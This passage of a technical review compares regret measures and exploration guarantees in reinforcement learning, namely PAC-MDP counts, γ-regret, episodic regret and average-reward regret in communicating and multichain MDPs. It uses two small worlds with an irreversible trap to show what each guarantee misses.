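The last row also implies that the criterion rules out the cautious learner that would have avoided the trap. A learner that never goes makes infinitely many mistakes in B, so a PAC-MDP learner can do this with probability at most δ. Since the two worlds look the same until the learner goes, it must also go in A with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 1%, any learner that meets the criterion at ε = 1 has at least a 99% chance of entering the trap, and the same holds for any ε below 9. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem about asymptotically optimal agents uses much the same logic, but here two small environments are enough.

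Szita and Szepesvári's alternative counts only bad actions. One more "stay" in B loses only 0.09 if the learner plays optimally afterwards, so at ε = 1 a learner that never goes makes no mistakes in either world. But the count would not reflect that this learner earns 90 in B when it could have earned 99. With ε below 0.09, every "stay" in B counts as a mistake, so the learner again has to go to limit its mistakes.

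A PAC-MDP guarantee is still useful because, with high probability, a learner that can recover from its mistakes won't go on missing a much better option forever. But Strehl and colleagues say they place no limit on "when the algorithm acts poorly or how poorly it acts". A PAC-MDP learner has no separate training phase, unlike a learner in the original theory of PAC learning, which makes all its mistakes in training, before it delivers its result. In Dong and colleagues' example, a PAC-MDP learner may act near-optimally for a million steps in the start state and make nearly all its mistakes after it leaves.

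## Regret measured along the learner's own path

Regret is the sum of the learner's losses over the T steps it has taken so far, so unlike a count of mistakes, it reflects the size of each loss. Researchers who study regret in discounted problems still evaluate the learner from its current state.

### Two definitions

He and colleagues use the same shortfall that Kakade's count compares with ε. The discounted regret after T steps is

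Σ [ V*(s_t) − V^A(s_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where V^A(s_t) is again the value of the learner's own continuation from s_t.

Liu and Su had earlier proposed a closely related measure, the γ-regret:

Σ [ (1 − γ)V*(s_t) − r_t ], summed over the same steps,

where r_t is the reward the learner receives at step t. Multiplying V* by 1 − γ turns it into a rate. If V* is 90 and γ is 0.99, a steady reward of 0.9 per step has the same discounted value, so the γ-regret compares the reward at that step with 0.9. It needs only the rewards up to step T, while the discounted regret also depends on what the learner will do afterwards.

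Apart from chance fluctuations, the γ-regret differs from (1 − γ) times the discounted regret by at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. This is because each reward counts towards the learner's continuation at its own step and at every earlier step, with weights 1, γ, γ², …. These weights sum to almost 1/(1 − γ), except for rewards near the start of the run, and a few rewards after step T also count. The difference doesn't grow with T, so in a long run a bound on one measure is nearly as good as a bound on the other. In a short run, or when both measures are small, the two can differ considerably.

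### A benchmark that fits the time available

Liu and Su objected to the usual benchmark for continuing problems, which is the highest average reward any policy can achieve in the long run. Traps were not their main concern.

In one example, a chain of N states joins two regions. The learner starts in the poorer region, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rewards in the richer region lie between 2 and 3, but the learner loses 1 in each state of the chain. It should cross and stay on the other side if it has far more than N steps, but should remain in the poorer region if it has N or fewer.

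Suppose N is 1,000 and the best steady rewards in the two regions are 1 and 3. A learner with 500 steps can earn at most 500, by staying. The long-run benchmark is 3 per step, or 1,500 in total, so the learner's regret is at least 1,000. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and crossing is worth about −100, so the benchmark is 1 per step and a learner that stays has zero γ-regret. Crossing is better only when 1/(1 − γ) is more than about 1,440 steps. The choice of γ therefore determines how much later rewards count in choosing the benchmark policy, and as γ approaches 1 the γ-regret becomes the usual average-reward regret.

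The learner in this example can cross in either direction, so no state is irrecoverable. Evaluating V* at the states the learner visits has a much larger effect when the learner can't go back.

### From mistake counts to regret

Any bound on the number of mistakes also gives a bound on regret. If at most N(ε) steps fall short by more than ε, each of these loses at most 1/(1 − γ), and each of the others loses at most ε. So

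discounted regret ≤ N(ε)/(1 − γ) + εT.

A smaller ε reduces the second term but increases the first. He et al. found the ε that best balances the two. If N(ε) grows like 1/ε^α, the resulting regret grows like T^(α/(α+1)). This gives T^(4/5) for Delayed Q-learning, T^(3/4) for R-MAX, and T^(2/3) for an algorithm with the best possible N(ε).

The conversion is loose because it assumes that every mistake loses the maximum amount. Liu and Su point out that a bound that held for all values of ε at once would give a better result. One could then add up how many steps lose more than 1, how many lose more than 2, and so on. For the best possible count, SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), this calculation gives a regret of about √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5. But a PAC-MDP algorithm usually receives one value of ε in advance, and its guarantee covers only that value.

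The two measures can also rank learners differently. A learner that loses 90 on each of ten steps and a learner that loses 0.9 on each of 1,000 steps both have a regret of 900. At ε = 1, the first has made ten mistakes and the second has made none.

### Double Q-learning with confidence bounds

Liu and Su gave the first algorithm designed for γ-regret. Like Delayed Q-learning, it does not use a model of the environment. It keeps two tables of state-action values, with every entry starting at 1/(1 − γ). At even steps, the learner takes the action with the highest value in the first table, then updates that value using the reward, an uncertainty bonus and the second table's value for the next state. At odd steps, the tables swap roles.

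The second table solves a problem that arises because a continuing learner has a single value function that depends on itself. An episodic learner can avoid this problem by keeping a separate set of values for each number of steps remaining, with each set depending only on the next one. Episodes also limit how much errors can grow, and there is no such limit without resets. In the standard episodic proof, an error can grow by a factor of 1 + 1/H at each step, which comes to at most about 2.7 over an episode of H steps.

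The learner also gives recent samples more weight than a plain average would. With γ = 0.99, the 100th sample of a state-action pair has a weight of about 50% when it arrives, and the 1,000th has 9%. Because the early samples still reflect the high starting values, this weighting makes the effect of those values fade faster.

The γ-regret of this algorithm is at most √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This corresponds to a discounted regret of at most √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^2.5, up to the same factors. This bound grows with T as √T, more slowly than the T^(2/3) bound that follows from the best mistake count.

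### UCBVI-γ

He and colleagues reduced the discounted regret by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ) with UCBVI-γ, which does store a model. It works as follows:

1. Every state-action pair starts at the value 1/(1 − γ).
2. The learner takes the action with the highest value in its current state and observes the next state.
3. It updates its counts, and estimates each transition probability as the fraction of tries that led to that next state.
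4. It substitutes its current values once into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the estimated probabilities, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If the result for a pair is lower than the old value, it replaces it.
5. It takes its next action and repeats the process.

The learner does only one round of planning per move, whereas R-MAX solves the equation completely. Since values can only fall, and the bonus is large enough to cover the likely errors, with high probability every value stays at or above the true optimal value.

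The main improvement is the bonus. Liu and Su's bonus allows for the value of the next state varying over its whole range, from 0 to 100, at every step, which would be a variance on the order of 10,000 per step. But over about 100 steps, the variances add up to roughly the variance of a single discounted return, which also lies between 0 and 100, so the average variance per step is only on the order of 100. UCBVI-γ estimates the variance for each pair and sets the bonus accordingly, with extra terms for pairs and next states that it has seldom tried.

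The proof starts from the gap at each step between the learner's estimate and the value it will actually get. The estimates are at least V*, so the sum of these gaps, G, is at least the regret. Each gap is at most γ times the gap at the next step, plus the bonus and estimation error for the action taken. Along a single path, the next-step gaps also sum to G, apart from small terms at the ends. Up to those terms, G ≤ γG + E, where E is the total of the bonuses and estimation errors, so G ≤ E/(1 − γ).

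What remains is to add up the errors. A pair with variance v that the learner has tried n times has an error of about √(v/n), which shrinks with every try. Over the whole run, the variances add up to about T/(1 − γ), and the sum of 1/n is about SA times a logarithm. The errors then total at most about √(SAT/(1 − γ)), and dividing by 1 − γ gives

discounted regret ≤ about √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5.

As with R-MAX, the proof does not require the learner to return to any state. A state-action pair that the learner can try only once, such as "go", adds only one large error to the sum.

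### The lower bound

He and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Their proof uses an environment made of a ring of S pairs of states. In the first state of each pair, the reward is 0 and every action leads to the second state with probability about 1 − γ, but one action is slightly more likely to lead there than the others. In the second state, the reward is 1, and the learner moves on to the next pair with probability 1 − γ. The learner has to find the best action separately in each pair.

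This environment has no trap, because the ring keeps bringing the learner back. The theorem's unavoidable regret comes only from the difficulty of telling similar actions apart. With the published constants, the bound is above zero only for problems with more than a billion actions, so the theorem is mainly about how regret grows.

### A long wait for the optimal rate

UCBVI-γ reaches the optimal rate only after about S³A²/(1 − γ)⁴ steps, because another term in its bound is larger until then. With 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, this takes 10¹⁶ steps. The result also assumes that SA is at least about 1/(1 − γ).

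Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, gave the first algorithm to reach the optimal rate without storing a model. Their method, Q-SlowSwitch-Adv, needs memory proportional to SA instead of S²A. It also changes its policy only when its estimates have changed substantially since the last switch. Ji and Li argue that this matters more without resets, since a drastic policy change can disturb the trajectory for a long time. Changing the policy on a fixed schedule with ever longer intervals would also keep the trajectory stable, but the learner could then keep choosing a bad action long after its estimates had changed.

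The "short burn-in time" in Ji and Li's title refers to how it grows with the number of states and actions. Their initial period is SA/(1 − γ)¹³, which grows more slowly with S and A than that of UCBVI-γ but much faster as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, it is shorter only if S²A exceeds 10¹⁸. The trade is a good one for the problems Ji and Li have in mind, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5-by-5 board, which has about 850 billion possible boards but at most 25 moves.

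Ma and Lee removed most of the dependence on γ as well. Their method, EUBRL, gives more weight to uncertainty when data are scarce. Its regret bound has an additional term of only S²A/(1 − γ)², and the method reaches the optimal rate after about S³A/(1 − γ) steps.

| Method | Discounted regret, leading term | Steps until the rate is optimal | With S = 100, A = 10, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Su | √(SAT)/(1−γ)^2.5 | never | never |
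| He and colleagues | √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 | S³A²/(1−γ)⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Ji and Li | √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 | SA/(1−γ)¹³ | 10²⁹ |
| Ma and Lee | √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 | S³A/(1−γ) | 10⁹ |

Zamir and colleagues match Ma and Lee's worst-case figures, after conversion from γ-regret, and do much better in environments with little randomness. Their algorithm, FOCUS, updates its values only when the number of times it has tried some state-action pair reaches a power of two, which happens at most 20 times per pair in a million steps. At each update, it solves the Bellman equation almost exactly instead of substituting its current estimates into the equation once. It also limits how far any state's estimate can rise above the lowest one.

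The leading term of their γ-regret bound is √(SA · Var), where Var is the sum of the variances of V* at the next state over the steps the learner takes. In a deterministic environment, Var is zero, and the rest of the bound is at most about SA/(1 − γ), with only logarithmic dependence on T. For the problem in the table, this is about 10⁵ after 10¹⁰ steps, compared with about 3 × 10⁷ for the general bound.

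Another kind of bound depends on the smallest difference in value between the best action in a state and any worse one. *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) proves a regret bound of this kind that grows only with the logarithm of T, but the bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶ divided by that difference. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)⁶ is 10¹², so the bound is informative only for extremely long runs.

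All of these methods are optimistic. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, proved the first regret bound for plain Q-learning, which has no bonuses and explores by sometimes acting at random. For one version, the bound grows like T^(9/10), up to logarithmic factors. But their general framework assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other under every policy it might use, which excludes traps.

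### Worlds A and B again

In world A, V* is 90 in the safe state and 0 in the trap. Each "stay" earns 0.9 against a benchmark of 0.9, so it adds nothing to the γ-regret. "Go" earns 0 against the same benchmark, so it adds 0.9. In the trap, the learner earns 0 against a benchmark of 0, which adds nothing more. The total γ-regret of a learner that goes is therefore 0.9, regardless of when it goes or how long it remains trapped. Over a million steps, a learner that goes at once earns 900,000 fewer units of reward than one that always stays.

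The discounted regret is larger because it also includes the steps leading up to the mistake. As before, the shortfall k steps before the learner enters the trap is 90 · 0.99^k. The sum over all k is at most 90/(1 − 0.99) = 9,000, so the discounted regret stays below 9,000 however long the learner waits or spends in the trap. For learners that decide at random, the same bound holds on average.

In world B, each "stay" adds 0.09 to the γ-regret and up to 9 to the discounted regret. The results over 10,000 steps are as follows, with averages for the learner that decides at random:

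| Learner | γ-regret in A | γ-regret in B | Discounted regret in A | Discounted regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | 0.9 | 0.99 | 90 | 0 |
| Stays for 239 steps, then goes | 0.9 | 22.5 | 8,193 | 1,341 |
| Goes with probability 1% at each step | 0.9 | 9.9 | 4,523 | 448 |
| Never goes | 0 | 900 | 0 | 90,000 |

Going at once has slightly higher γ-regret in world B, where it is the best thing to do, than in world A, where it is a disaster. In B, the unpaid step adds 0.99 to the regret, and later rewards never offset it because the benchmark rises to 1 when the learner reaches the better state. In A, the benchmark falls to zero, so being trapped adds no further regret. The difference between the worlds is small compared with the 100 by which the two measures can disagree, but everything γ-regret records about the trap is also small on that scale.

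Ji and Li, like Ma and Lee, use a slightly different discounted regret, in which the learner's current policy continues unchanged. Ji and Li expect this version to be larger in general, because a learner's policy usually improves. In world A, the policy gets worse, so this version is smaller. A learner that stays for 239 steps has zero regret on those steps, since staying forever would be optimal, and then a regret of 90 when it goes.

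Under every version, sublinear regret in all MDPs forces the learner into the trap, much as a PAC-MDP guarantee does. If the learner is still in the safe state after T steps in world B, its γ-regret is 0.09T. So if its expected γ-regret over 10,000 steps is at most 90, the chance that it is still in the safe state is at most 10% in either world. With sublinear regret, this chance tends to zero as T grows.

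The trapped learner may not have learned that choosing "go" was a mistake. UCBVI-γ can try "go" only once, so the bonus for "go" never shrinks and its estimated value stays at 100. If something returned the learner to the safe state, it would choose "go" again. Moulin and Neu call their regret only superficially similar to the discounted regret, since they evaluate each policy from the initial state. By their measure, a policy of going in world A adds 0.9 to the regret at every step, whereas the γ-regret is 0.9 in total.

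### Why the early steps escape the bound

Even without traps, a regret guarantee can have little to do with the original objective, the discounted reward from the first step. The following argument is derived from the published bounds but is not a theorem in any of these papers.

No step can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted regret after T steps is at most T/(1 − γ) for any learner, even one that always does the worst possible thing. A bound is informative only when it is lower than this. For the optimal rate,

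√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 < T/(1 − γ) only if T > SA/(1 − γ).

Until about step SA/(1 − γ), the bound allows the learner to incur the maximum possible regret at every step. But the original objective multiplies the reward at step T by γ^T, which is about e^(−(1−γ)T). At T = SA/(1 − γ), this weight is about e^(−SA).

With two states and two actions, as in worlds A and B, the bound becomes informative after 400 steps at the earliest, when only 1.8% of the weight is left. With ten states and two actions, it takes 2,000 steps, and about two billionths is left. For the larger problem in the table, with 100 states and 10 actions, the remaining weight is negligible.

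This calculation underestimates the number of steps because it ignores constants, logarithms and the additional terms. With Ma and Lee's additional term, the larger problem takes about 10⁷ steps instead of 10⁵. With the published constants of UCBVI-γ and a failure probability of 1%, even the problem with two states and two actions takes more than 10¹⁶ steps. Such constants result largely from choices that simplify the proof and are a poor guide to how the algorithm performs.

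Better proofs could lower these figures, but not to zero. Liu and Su proved that for every algorithm and every T up to SA, there is an environment in which the expected γ-regret is at least T/20, an average of 5% of the largest possible reward per step. In their construction, the learner moves around a ring of states whatever it does, and it has to find the slightly better action in each one. In SA steps, it visits each state only often enough to try each action once. With 100 states and 10 actions, the bound applies to the first 1,000 steps, by which point discounting at γ = 0.99 has reduced the weight of a reward to 0.004% of its original value.

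Regret along the learner's own path restarts the discounting at every step, so a late step counts as much as the first. This suits a learner that will run for a very long time and whose later rewards matter as much as its early ones. But it gives almost no assurance about the run's discounted reward measured from the start.

### Forgiving earlier errors

He and colleagues warned that low discounted regret doesn't ensure that the learner has found a good policy. Plaut and colleagues object to the comparison itself, which they describe as "defining regret relative to prior errors", citing both He and colleagues and Liu and Su. The comparison ignores whether the best policy would have led to better states. They consider it unsuitable where some errors are irreparable, since a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. In their own work, the agent and its mentor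 start in the same state and then follow separate paths. By that standard, a learner that goes in world A loses 0.9 on every remaining step if its mentor would have stayed.

Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that γ-regret may look weaker for this reason. They reply that the comparison with the agent's own trajectory makes sublinear bounds possible without assumptions about which states lead to which.

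The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Worlds A and B rule out a sublinear guarantee against a policy that starts in the same state and follows its own path, so a guarantee that covers every MDP has to leave out some of that loss. The bounds hold in environments with traps because the sum omits the loss from being trapped, so a lower γ-regret is no evidence that a learner is less likely to enter a trap. That loss is the main thing the vehicle's owner would want to know about.

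The objection is much weaker in environments where the learner can always return to earlier states. Zamir and colleagues show that γ-regret can be used there to control regret against the best long-run average reward.

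## Assuming mistakes can be undone: episodes and connected environments

If a learner can always recover from its mistakes, researchers can compare it with the best policy from the start state and still prove sublinear regret. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, regards some assumption of this kind as necessary for "any hope for a vanishing regret". In the episodic setting, an external reset returns the learner to the start. The alternative is to assume that the environment is connected, so that the learner can return on its own.

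### Regret over episodes

Suppose the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, or T = KH steps in total. Let V*(s) now stand for the largest expected total reward over H steps from start state s, without discounting, and let V^k(s) be the total that the learner's policy in episode k can expect. The episodic regret is

Σ [ V*(s_k) − V^k(s_k) ], summed over k = 1, …, K,

where s_k is the state in which episode k begins. Every term refers to a start state, regardless of where the previous episode ended. No term can exceed H, because no reward exceeds 1, so a mistake costs at most one episode.

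With 100-step episodes, a learner that goes on the first step loses 90 in world A. It can reduce this loss by waiting. If it first goes on step j of the first episode, it loses 0.9 · (101 − j) in A and 0.1 · (j − 1) in B, so at j = 91 it loses 9 in either world. Whichever step it chooses, it loses nothing in later episodes because it then knows what "go" does. Without restarts, the worst-case loss grows with the length of the run.

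### UCBVI

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced UCBVI, the method that He and colleagues adapted to discounted problems. UCBVI uses the same kind of model and uncertainty bonus as UCBVI-γ, but plans for a fixed number of steps. Before each episode, it computes a value for every action in every state, working backwards from the last step. It then uses these values to choose its actions throughout the episode.

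In world A, UCBVI-γ gets only one try at "go" in the single run. With episodes, the learner may try "go" in several of them, since one try does not prove that the outcome is always the same. Each try reduces the bonus, until "go" looks worse than "stay".

The regret of UCBVI is at most √(HSAT) + H²S²A + H√T, up to constants and logarithms. Azar and colleagues show that if SA is at least H, the first term dominates once T reaches H³S³A, and it then matches the lower bound that holds for all algorithms. With H = 100, S = 100 and A = 10, that threshold is 10¹³ steps, or 10¹¹ episodes. According to Zamir and colleagues, much later work on episodic learning has tried to shorten this initial period.

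### A policy that is good from the start

For UCBVI, the main term in the average regret per episode is H · √(SA/K), which tends to zero as K grows. A learner with restarts therefore eventually learns a policy that performs well from the starting state and, unlike a continuing learner, can use it in the next episode.

The guarantee covers only runs that end after H steps. Suppose "go" in world A paid 1 on the way into the trap. The optimal episodic policy would then go on the last step of every episode, because 1 is more than 0.9 and the next episode would begin in the safe state. A robot trained this way would be badly prepared for a run in which nobody returns it to the safe state.

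### Communicating environments, diameter and span

An MDP is communicating if the learner can get from any state to any other under some policy. Its diameter D is the largest expected travel time between two states when the learner takes the fastest route. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy, such as a robot's position in its shipping crate.

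In these environments, the highest achievable long-run average reward, called the optimal gain ρ*, is the same from every state. The usual regret is the sum of ρ* − r_t over the steps of the run. Unlike the benchmark in the γ-regret, ρ* does not fall when the learner enters a bad state, so the regret includes the full loss incurred there.

The start state still makes a limited difference. The bias span is the largest long-run gap in total reward between two start states when the learner acts optimally from each. It never exceeds D, because a learner in the worse state can reach the better one within D steps on average and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step.

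Neither world A nor world B is weakly communicating, because the learner can stay in the safe state forever but cannot return to it after leaving. The optimal gain in A is 0.9 from the safe state and 0 from the trap, while in B it is 1 from both. Dai calls an MDP recoverable if the optimal gain is the same from every state, which makes B recoverable and A irrecoverable. By this definition, an irreversible change can be harmless or even desirable, such as stirring cream into coffee. In the example, a learner that knows its environment is recoverable can rule out world A and leave the safe state at once.

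### UCRL2

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter together with UCRL2, the standard optimistic method for communicating MDPs:

1. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability.
2. It considers all the MDPs that fit within these ranges and finds the one with the highest optimal gain.
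3. It follows the best policy for that MDP until it has doubled its number of tries of some state-action pair, and then updates the ranges.

Nothing resets the learner between these phases. The proof relies on connectedness to limit how much reward the learner can lose because of a wrong estimate. If the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the optimistic model includes every route in the true MDP. The values of two states in that model can therefore differ by at most D, so the reward lost to an error in a transition probability is at most about D times the size of the error.

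Adding up the errors gives a regret of at most DS√(AT), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(DSAT) in general. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the upper bound with its constant of 34 and notes that the learner does not need to know D, which the 2013 paper relies on in its own analysis.

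### Closing the gap

The two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS). *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) uses tighter confidence intervals to reduce the upper bound to √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any state and action.

The diameter can also overstate the difficulty. Dai replaces it with the largest expected loss of reward when moving between two states, compared with earning 1 at every step. If a learner is stuck for 1,000 steps but earns 0.8 on each, the diameter is at least 1,000, but the learner loses only 200 in reward over those steps. UCRL2's bound still holds with this smaller number in place of the diameter.

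*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) replaced the diameter with the bias span and extended the guarantee to weakly communicating MDPs. Its algorithm needs an upper bound on the span in advance, and nobody has found an efficient way to run it. A later method, SCAL, achieves the same guarantee efficiently but still needs the upper bound. According to Zamir and colleagues, the first method to match the lower bound, in 2019, had both of REGAL's drawbacks, and PMEVI-DT removed both in 2024 but has an enormous initial period. Their own method, FOCUS, greatly shortens that period.

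| Method | Regret, leading term | Must know the span | Steps until the rate is optimal | With S = 3, A = 2, span = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | never | never |
| REGAL | span · S√(AT) | yes | never | never |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span · SAT) | no | span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ | 10³⁵ |
| FOCUS, span known | √(span · SAT) | yes | span · S³A | 540 |
| FOCUS, span unknown | √(span · SAT) | no | span² · S³A | 5,400 |

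### From γ-regret to average reward

Zamir and colleagues obtained these results by running a discounted method with γ very close to 1. For any weakly communicating MDP they prove that

average-reward regret ≤ γ-regret + (1 − γ) · span(V*) · T,

where span(V*) is the gap between the highest and lowest discounted value V* of any state. At each step, the γ-regret compares the reward with (1 − γ)V*(s_t) instead of ρ*. Since ρ* is at most 1 − γ times the highest V*, the two benchmarks differ by at most (1 − γ) · span(V*) in the learner's favour. Adding this up over T steps gives the last term.

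In a weakly communicating MDP, span(V*) is at most twice the bias span, however close γ is to 1. With γ = 1 − 1/T, the last term therefore has the same bound, which does not grow with T. Most earlier γ-regret bounds are useless at this γ because they contain a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which equals T. The bound for FOCUS depends on span(V*) instead.

In world A, span(V*) is 0.9/(1 − γ), so the last term of the inequality would be 0.9T for every γ. This is the loss from being trapped, which the γ-regret leaves out.

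### A trap that slowly releases the learner

Suppose the learner can escape from the trap in world A to the safe state with probability q at each step. The world becomes communicating, with a diameter of 1/q. At q = 1%, a learner that goes once loses about 90 units, much as it would with 100-step episodes. At q = one in a million, it loses about 900,000. Sublinear regret is possible in both cases, but in the second it may take impractically long to achieve.

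*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) uses a version of "Heaven or Hell" with a start state and two states that the agent can never leave, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with 0. The paper proves that weak communication is enough to make sublinear regret possible again.

Let both of the permanent states return the learner to the start with probability q per step. The diameter is then about 1/q, and the bias span is exactly 1/q. No learner's regret can exceed T, so UCRL2's bound is informative only if

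DS√(AT) < T, or T > D²S²A.

With q = one in a million, S = 3 and A = 2, the bound is uninformative for the first 1.8 × 10¹³ steps, or about 570 years at a thousand steps per second. This calculation leaves out constants and logarithms. Including them, with the published constant of 34 and a failure probability of 1%, raises the figure to about 10¹⁸ steps.

The same calculation for FOCUS shows how much it helps to know how slow recovery can be:

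| Release probability q | Loss from one wrong choice | UCRL2 | FOCUS, span known | FOCUS, span unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 1.8 × 10⁵ steps | 3,200 steps | 5.6 × 10⁵ steps |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁹ steps | 320,000 steps | 5.4 × 10⁹ steps |
| 0.0001% | about 1,000,000 | 1.8 × 10¹³ steps | 32 million steps | 5.4 × 10¹³ steps |

If the learner does not know the span, the newest bound is no better here than the one from 2010. Little improvement is possible, because Zamir and colleagues proved that an algorithm without this knowledge cannot combine the optimal leading term with an additional term much smaller than span² · SA, which is 6 × 10¹² in the last row.

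Under discounting, a trap that takes a very long time to escape has almost the same value as a permanent one. With γ = 0.99 and a one-in-a-million chance q of escape at each step, the trap in world A has value 0.009, compared with 90 for the safe state. The environment is connected, but the discounted objective gives little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away, and escape usually takes far longer.

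### A good policy from one connected run

In a connected environment, a learner can also end with a policy that is good from every state. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) gave the first guarantees of this kind for a single run in any weakly communicating MDP. The learner first acts at random, with every action having some chance of being chosen, and lists the states it keeps returning to. It then collects data on each of them. Under a fixed random policy, successive visits to a state give independent samples of what happens next, so returning to a state partly replaces restarting there.

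The number of steps needed to learn a policy whose gain is within ε of optimal grows like 1/ε². Lee and colleagues have a version for communicating MDPs that needs no prior knowledge of the environment. But "good from every state" here refers to the long-run average reward, which a policy can optimize even if it performs badly for its first thousand steps. An episodic guarantee covers the rewards within each episode, including the first ones.

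### States the learner cannot reach

Connectedness can also fail because the designer has listed states that never occur. In a standard simulated taxi problem, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable from any start. UCRL2 assigns the highest possible reward to states it has never seen and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret can grow linearly even though nothing bad can happen to the learner.

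*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) solved this with TUCRL. If the learner has tried an action more than √(t/(SA)) times by step t without reaching a new state, TUCRL temporarily assumes that the action never leads to one. With 100 states (S) and 10 actions (A), the cut-off after ten million steps is 100 tries. The cut-off rises with t, so the learner reconsiders these actions from time to time. In the taxi problem, TUCRL learned while UCRL2's regret kept growing linearly.

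TUCRL needs no knowledge of the span or of which states are reachable. Its regret is at most about D√(ΓSAT) + D²S³A, where D and the quantities under the root refer only to the reachable part. But the learner must start in a state it can return to from every state it can reach. This assumption excludes world A, where the learner can reach the trap and cannot leave it.

Not knowing which states are reachable reduces a learner's reward even when each mistake does little harm. Fruit and colleagues describe a state with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the learner there, while the other gives no reward and leads with probability ε to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. If ε is zero, each try of the second action loses half a unit of reward, but if ε is positive, the learner should keep trying until it reaches the better state.

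Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do well in both cases. If its regret grows only like a power of log T when ε is zero, it cannot also have low regret, for every positive ε, after a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. Logarithmic regret allows only a few wasted tries. When ε is 1 in 1,000, a learner that tries the second action 14 times in a million steps (about the natural logarithm of a million) has a 1.4% chance of finding the better state. They argue that a learner should accept the wasted tries. TUCRL does, and its regret keeps growing like √T.

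### Recovery under discounting

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines recoverability for environments that need not be MDPs. The definition compares a learner that always acts optimally with one that acts as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the optimal policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected discounted values from step t onward approaches zero as t grows.

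A learner can draw an environment from its current beliefs, follow the best policy for that environment until later rewards hardly matter, and then draw again. Its undiscounted regret against the best policy followed from the start is sublinear if its initial beliefs give the true environment nonzero probability, the environment is recoverable, and the discounting meets some further conditions.

Recoverability is a very strong requirement when γ is constant. Suppose the trap in world A releases the learner with probability 1/2 at each step. At γ = 0.99, the trap is worth 88.2 and the safe state 90. A learner that keeps choosing "go" spends two thirds of its time in the trap, so its average shortfall when it switches does not shrink with t. The environment therefore fails the definition, even though recovery takes two steps on average. Leike and colleagues note that weakly communicating environments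 in general fail it with a constant γ but satisfy it if the learner looks further and further ahead over time. One discount function that meets this condition makes the horizon grow roughly like √t. If a trap holds the learner for a million steps, that horizon would be long enough only after hundreds of billions of steps.

Without recoverability, even a learner that knows the environment perfectly, and so has no need to explore, can have linear regret, because discounting may lead it to choose the trap. Suppose that staying gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while "go" gives 0 on the first step, 1 on each of the next 300 steps, and 0 forever after. At γ = 0.99, going is worth about 94 and staying is worth 90, so the optimal discounted policy goes. Over a million steps it earns 300 units of reward, whereas staying would earn 900,000.

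### Regions with no way back

An MDP is multichain if, under some policy, the agent can settle in more than one separate part of the environment. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, argue that this is true of essentially every real system with irrevocable decisions, such as a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again. If they are right, the assumption of weak communication fails in many of the cases where safety matters most.

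Yu and Heidt's method works in any finite multichain MDP, but it requires the transition graph, which shows where each action can lead but not with what probability. The learner uses the graph to find the groups of states it can move around in indefinitely. It learns the best average reward within each group, then decides for each group whether to stay or leave through a particular exit. They prove that the resulting policy eventually achieves the optimal gain from every state.

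With the graph, the learner in worlds A and B would know that "go" is irreversible before trying it. It would still have to decide whether to stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or leave for the second state, whose reward is not in the graph. To learn that reward, it needs data from the second state. Yu and Heidt let the data come from a simulator or from several runs, since one run may not pass through every relevant part of the environment. They suggest that a learner could discover the graph by exploring, but in a single run it would have to take the irreversible actions to identify them.

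Dai likewise proposes judging learning in such environments over many starts, as with successive patients in a medical trial, and conjectures that the unavoidable regret grows at least in proportion to the number of separate regions. If so, exploring each new region would ruin at least one learner's run.

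## Sampling any state at will: the generative model

With a generative model, the learner can encounter traps in simulation. If a simulated robot slides down a slope it can't climb, the learner has used one sample and can take the next from any state.

No simulated mistake cuts the learner off from the rest of the environment, so the learner can collect data on every state-action pair and use them to compute a policy that is near-optimal from every state, including the start. In *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, Jamieson calls the generative model "the most favorable data collection model".

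### Worlds A and B with a simulator

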